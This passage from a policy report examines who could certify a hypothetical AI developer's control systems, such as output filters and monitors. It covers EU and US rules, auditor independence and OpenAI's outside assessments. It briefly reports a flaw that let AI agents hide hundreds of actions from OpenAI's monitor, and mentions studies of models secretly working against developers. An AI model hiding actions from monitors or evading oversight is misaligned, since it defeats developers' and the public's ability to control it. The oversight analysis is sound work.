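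The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The cybersecurity duty could cover Larkfield's firmware, but the Act lets providers do the testing themselves and doesn't require an outside audit.

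The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models with systemic risk, which the Act doesn't require. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators. These evaluations mainly concern the model and its risks, so they wouldn't replace an examination of Larkfield's update process.

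California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, and impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, each law requires safety frameworks (published plans for managing catastrophic risks), transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The laws apply to any covered developer whose models people in the state can use, so Larkfield couldn't avoid them by moving its headquarters.

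California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, but doesn't require them to use any. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended version is due to take effect in January 2027.

Accounts differ on whether New York requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the state requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either of the other states. Latham & Watkins' account is more likely to be right about the amended New York act, because Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next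 phase of AI regulation* (2026) also describes the act as relying on companies' own assessments and disclosures.

| Rule | Does it require an outside assessment? | What the assessment covers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | – | Duties since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Mainly the model and its systemic risks | With the Act's duties |
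| California, SB 53 | No | – | January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Apparently not | – | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | Whether the company follows its safety framework | Audits from January 2028 |

Illinois adopted its law on 6 July 2026. The framework must cover subjects including thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures against it, incident response and the security of model weights. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, companies must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. This would provide much more information than the Accord, which lets a company keep the whole report private.

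However, each company writes the framework that the auditor tests it against. If Larkfield's framework includes the two-person rule for the output filter, the auditor can check whether every change followed it. If the framework requires only "appropriate controls", almost any arrangement would pass. Companies rarely set measurable targets for their safeguards, so auditors may have little to measure. The law could even discourage companies from setting precise targets, because a company that promises a 95% detection rate can fail an audit more easily than one that promises to do its best.

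TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The concern is reasonable for vague frameworks, but the legislature could have addressed it by requiring measurable targets as well as audits.

The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and roughly the minimum price of an AAL-2 audit. The fines alone therefore give a large developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. A public summary with bad findings could matter more, particularly to business customers.

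### Licensed verifiers in California

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise private "independent verification organisations", the approach that Fathom promotes. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of AI companies' compliance with California law to register with the state.

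Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm caused by AI. The strength of this incentive depends on how much liability the company expects, so one that rarely loses in court would gain little from an audit, even if its controls were poor.

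On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and having the government verify a "kill switch". The kill switch would suit certification well, because an assessor could test it the same way as OpenAI's Control Room.

### The proposals before Congress

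Congress has three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
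| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Approval | No general approval requirement, but the government can block a dangerous model | Required before the release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Government evaluators inside companies | No | No | Yes, with tests before internal or public use |
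| Stage | Introduced in July 2026; revised version outlined in November | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act gives companies and their verifiers the most freedom. It sets no binding federal safety standards. As introduced, it would license private organisations to judge whether a company adequately reduces catastrophic risk, and let them develop their own methods. Fathom (2026) praises the government's power to withdraw a verifier's licence, but wants the government to also be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, if an assessor reported that one employee could disable Larkfield's filter, the regulator might have to wait for a much more serious danger before acting.

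The original bill would have limited new state rules on audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that give more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Without this change, Illinois's audits might never begin.

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the approval regulation in *Certified Safe*, but a licence granted on release day would still need rules for later updates. Approval before release would also do little about a powerful model that only employees use.

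The SAFE AI Act would address that problem by having government evaluators test models before employees use them too. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep humans in charge of AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people or companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could set stricter rules. Most measures would start 18 months after the bill became law.

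A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But its definitions include only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. Congress could cover such incidents by including internal models and tests with any connection to outside systems.

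Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require the NSA to review covered models before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released if the NSA lacked the staff to finish its review in time.

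A draft bill circulated by Anthropic would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The government would therefore have little power to act on most of what the evaluators found. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state rules on outside evaluation.

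Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some Republicans also want AI rules. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted measures he thinks could hold back the industry. Larkfield should therefore prepare for the Illinois audits rather than wait for a federal scheme.

### What made other industries adopt security standards

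Companies in other industries adopted security standards when refusing meant losing something they needed. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared US security rules in several industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Some rules rewarded companies that complied, for example with access to government contracts, while others punished noncompliance through fines or public disclosure.

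Nuclear power companies have one of the strongest incentives to adopt certain safeguards, because they need a licence to operate a plant and must have those safeguards in place to hold one. Governments got involved because a serious accident would harm many people besides the owner. More than 89 million Americans, for example, live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a chemical company that considered only its own losses might not spend enough to protect them. The same applies to Larkfield, since most victims of a biological weapon would not be its customers.

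Even compulsory rules worked poorly when the people enforcing them lacked money, skill or current guidance.

| Industry | Reason to comply | Problem the study describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Federal security rules for high-risk sites | Officials hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Health care | Federal law on patient data | The number of investigators fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while breaches and complaints rose |
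| Electricity | Voluntary standards at first, then legal penalties | Some companies didn't fully follow the voluntary standards |
| Payment cards | Common rules set by an industry body | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates |
| Cloud services for government | Permission to sell to federal agencies | Approvals took so long that some agencies used uncertified services |

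The electricity industry is the closest comparison to the Accord. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry created voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, even though one weak company could endanger the whole grid. The industry body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still helps write the standards, but the government approves them and companies can be fined for ignoring them.

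In the payment card example, a company could obtain a certificate despite serious flaws because the approved testing tool missed them. Larkfield's output filter could pass in the same way if a standard named a single test set that missed the filter's flaws. Certifiers should therefore test their tools on systems with known weaknesses and replace any tools that miss those weaknesses.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to AI security. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also consider them the most burdensome for companies. Making approval a condition of federal contracts ranks second because it covers only companies that want those contracts. An industry-run certificate ranks third because companies can opt out, and self-regulation ranks last. These ratings are expert judgements. The researchers had little public data on how secure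 companies were under each set of rules, so they couldn't establish which rules worked best.

A federal contract condition may still be the quickest way to give certification real value. An agency could require a current certificate for the output filter and the monitor before buying Larkfield's service, and stop using it if the certificate lapsed. The June order doesn't prevent this, because its bar on licensing concerns the early-access process. The condition would protect the public only if Larkfield used the same controls for its other customers.

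### For and against voluntary standards

The best argument for voluntary standards is that they can take effect sooner than laws. The Accord's first deadlines come three months after the companies signed it. Illinois audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues measured, about five major models could appear in 18 months.

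Companies also know their systems better than regulators do. Engineers who have run a filter on live traffic can tell which tests reveal real faults and which only create paperwork. According to Mitch and colleagues, people may also follow rules more willingly if they helped write them. When a government writes technical rules and doesn't revise them, they can become outdated, as the chemical guidance did.

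Companies can agree on dates quickly without having good controls. If Larkfield signed the Accord and its auditor found that the monitor missed half of the planted events, Larkfield could replace the auditor and keep the report private. It would face no fine, and it might not lose any customers because they wouldn't know about the finding.

Competition makes this more likely. If Larkfield delays a release by a month to repair its monitor and a rival with the same fault does not, Larkfield loses business because it acted responsibly. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports a similar argument from Sen. Schiff, that companies putting safety first risk falling behind. A compulsory standard reduces the problem by making both companies repair the fault.

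Voluntary standards can also favour large companies. The Accord's six signatories plan to develop standards together, and the government showed its draft testing rules to the leading developers before showing them to the public. These companies could choose requirements that suit their own systems, or requirements so weak that they would have to change very little. If customers then began to demand compliance, smaller companies might have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

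Compulsory rules can favour large companies too, a concern Mitch and colleagues raise about strict security requirements. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $10 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $500 million only 0.2%. The revenue threshold in the state laws largely avoids this problem, though it also exempts a small company with a very dangerous model from the Illinois audit.

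AI could sensibly follow the electricity industry's path. The companies could publish the internal standards they have promised for January 2027, and outside experts could turn the useful parts into tests with pass marks. A law would then make the tests compulsory and penalise companies that fail to fix the problems auditors find. Outside experts are necessary because even the electricity industry left out some recommended cybersecurity practices when it wrote the grid's standards.

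## Who is competent and independent enough to certify?

No single organisation is known to have both the skills and the authority to certify all four of Larkfield's control systems. An accounting firm could check six months of approvals but would struggle to break a filter. An AI evaluation group could probably break the filter but has no official standing to certify it.

| Candidate | What it does best | Access it usually gets | Legal standing | Who pays |
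|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms, such as Sensiba | Checking from records whether staff followed a control | A client's records and staff | Licensed accountants can sign SOC 2 reports | The client |
| Security-audit firms, such as Schellman and NCC Group | Examining or attacking networks, code and access rights | The systems named in the contract | Accreditation for some work, such as ISO certificates | The client |
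| AI evaluation groups, such as METR and Apollo Research | Finding out what models can do and how they behave | Whatever each AI company agrees to | None as certifiers | Philanthropists and, for some groups, AI companies |
| Common Criteria laboratories | Testing firmware, chips and other clearly defined products | Design documents and, at higher levels, source code | Accreditation, with a national body that issues the certificate | The client |
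| Government institutes, such as AISI and CAISI | Testing for dangerous abilities | Models before release, by voluntary agreement | Public bodies, with no known power to certify control systems | Taxpayers |

Skilled people are also scarce. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo had 15 to 20. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. If each of the Accord's six signatories needed a team that size, that would take 36 people, about twice Apollo's staff in January.

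Larkfield would therefore need several assessors. A security-audit firm could lead, with a laboratory testing the firmware and an evaluation group testing the filter and the monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the lead auditor should take responsibility for the specialists' work too, and suggests that the lead sign the findings. Otherwise a well-known firm could endorse tests it doesn't understand.

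The clear advantage of government institutes is that their income doesn't depend on pleasing Larkfield. The paper still favors private auditors under public supervision, arguing that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, which shows that a government can recruit good testers. But an institute with about a hundred specialists could hardly reassess each provider every time it changes a filter.

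### Whom have the Accord's signatories hired?

The six companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. OpenAI has announced the most. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that will work with the company.

| Group | Task at OpenAI | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to |
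| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The agreed work covers one training run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

According to ITPro, OpenAI said this work supports its commitments under the Accord, which is weaker than naming any of the four as its Accord auditor. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, would come closest to what the Accord asks for, but METR and OpenAI hadn't yet agreed on its scope.

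METR has also worked inside Anthropic, though Anthropic isn't known to have named METR as its Accord auditor. Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX aren't known to have named an auditor.

### What the Accord leaves to the companies

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that the Accord has a critical gap because it calls for independent assessments without defining who may perform them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of assessors' work.

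Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. A rule requiring accreditation would bring the firm business and might exclude groups such as METR. But anyone can confirm the main point by reading the two-page Accord. Desai also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and the candidates in the table above fit that description.

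### How payment can bias an honest assessor

Suppose Larkfield's monitor is poor, and any competent assessor has an 80% chance of failing it. If Larkfield picks one assessor at random, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can first ask five assessors for an informal opinion, the chance that at least one would pass the monitor is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, provided they judge independently. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and customers see only the favourable certificate. A public register of every assessment that Larkfield starts or discusses would reveal the other four consultations.

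Larkfield can get a similar result by narrowing the scope. If it knows that its filter works badly in Turkish, it can ask to have the filter assessed only in English. The certificate would be accurate, but many customers wouldn't notice the restriction.

The prospect of repeat business puts pressure on an auditor even when its contract guarantees the fee whatever the result, because the client can decline to renew. If an audit costs $1 million a year and clients usually stay for five years, an unfavourable first report puts $4 million in later fees at risk.

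Assessors who take no money can face the same pressure, because they need access to do their research. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it accepts no funding from frontier AI companies. But a company can decline to invite METR back, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access.

A firm that sells advice has another conflict. If it designed Larkfield's procedure for handling alerts, a bad audit result would also be a criticism of its own work. A possible sale can also compromise a certifier's independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but a certifier shouldn't negotiate its own sale to a company it assesses.

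Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Neither fact shows that anyone changed a finding, but some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the companies.

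### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year, after using misleading accounts to hide its debts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, which was about $9 billion. Other industries treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, so Andersen would have passed that test easily. The partners who handled Enron probably depended on it far more than the firm did. Larkfield's certifier should therefore limit the share of its revenue, and of each lead auditor's pay, that comes from one client.

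Certifying AI controls differs from financial auditing in two ways. Investigators could check Enron's accounts against established accounting rules, but an assessor who passes a weak filter may have written the criteria. AI also has far fewer large companies to audit. If a specialist firm's only clients were the six Accord signatories, each would provide an average of 17% of its revenue, which is above the usual limit.

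The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. While developing the aircraft, Boeing gave a flight-control program more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials didn't know. The program contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

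Larkfield could make the same mistake if its own engineers decided which updates to report. But Larkfield changes its filters every week, far more often than an aircraft's design changes, so its engineers would still have to run the routine tests.

The FAA also had powers that no AI certifier has. It could refuse to certify the aircraft, and regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash. A filter that starts to miss dangerous answers may cause no visible accident, and a certifier that did notice the failure could only withdraw the certificate.

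### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

Rules for assessors already exist for one kind of AI certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Together, the two standards set rules on four matters:

- **Competence.** The certification body must define what its auditors need to know, including about AI, and make sure that each audit team has that knowledge.
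- **Time.** It must work out how long each audit needs and record its reasons, which makes it harder to win clients by offering a very quick audit.
- **Advice.** It may not advise companies on the management systems that it certifies. An auditor who has advised a client elsewhere normally has to wait two years before auditing that client.
- **The decision.** Someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to issue the certificate.

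An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks that certifiers follow these rules. The rules on advice and decisions would work almost unchanged for a certificate covering Larkfield's control systems. The competence rules wouldn't be enough, because they concern auditing how a company manages AI, and an auditor could meet them without having attacked a filter. Even under these rules, the client chooses and pays the certifier.

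### Remedies for auditors of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that every accredited auditor learn the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with the option of then earning endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would bring in university researchers. The endorsements should expire quickly, since someone who could break the best filters in 2025 may not be able to break the best ones in 2027.

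Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors. A long wait would exclude many of the people who understand current systems, so the paper suggests that recent employees could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

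Published, standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Readers would know who performed an assessment, what access they had and who could remove passages from the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a first standard, AEF-1, which requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result.

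None of these measures changes who pays. The paper lists insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers and an industry levy as alternatives, but finds too little evidence to recommend one. It called for progress on this by the end of 2026, but the Accord's signatories are instead about to hire their own auditors.

A levy looks the most promising. If six companies each paid $3 million a year into a fund, the $18 million would cover a $1 million audit of each company and leave $12 million for firmware laboratories, red teams and repeat tests. The fund would choose the auditors, so Larkfield couldn't look for a lenient one. Insurers also have a reason to want accurate audits, but only for losses their policies cover, and AIUC's insurance has the same weakness.

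Someone must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It might also give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reach the same conclusion. Much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from controlling it.

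Such a body would need a law granting it those powers. California's plans to register AI auditors and recognise verification organisations are a start. Auditors may also need legal protection. A small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest companies if one lawsuit over an honest report could bankrupt it. The paper proposes protecting only auditors who follow accepted practice, so that careless ones remain liable.

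### Giving assessors access to secrets

AI companies worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is reasonable, since METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Outside reviewers can do useful work under strict security. In the review that CNA describes, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Both had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They could examine internal code and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

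The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no right to say what it had removed. OpenAI said it had repaired all the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. A certifier would have to test them before relying on the monitor.

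The terms OpenAI announced in November drew more criticism. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

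OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. According to Boise State Public Radio, it also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

A company has good reason to check the background of anyone who will see its code, but a much weaker case for choosing which employees a certifier interviews, because it may leave out the one who saw a control fail. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Nightingale's researchers, OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

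Apollo did obtain some useful rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

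These rights suit a research project, which can end without an answer, but a certifier has to reach a decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. If Larkfield wouldn't let its certifier speak to the night shift, the certificate shouldn't cover what happens to alerts at night.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

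Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. The company hasn't publicly specified what the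 researchers did.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

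Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that remaining employees would now expect the same treatment if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

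The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing more secrets or used a vague rule to remove critics. Either way, an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR could get them fired will probably say less in the next one. An assessor might then hear only from people who have nothing critical to report.

Larkfield could reduce this risk before an assessment begins. Its contract with the certifier could list the subjects that any employee may discuss without permission, such as failed tests, ignored alerts and uses of the emergency procedure. Larkfield would have to give the independent board committee written reasons before disciplining anyone over contact with the certifier. The certifier would also have the right to speak again to anyone it had interviewed who later left the company.
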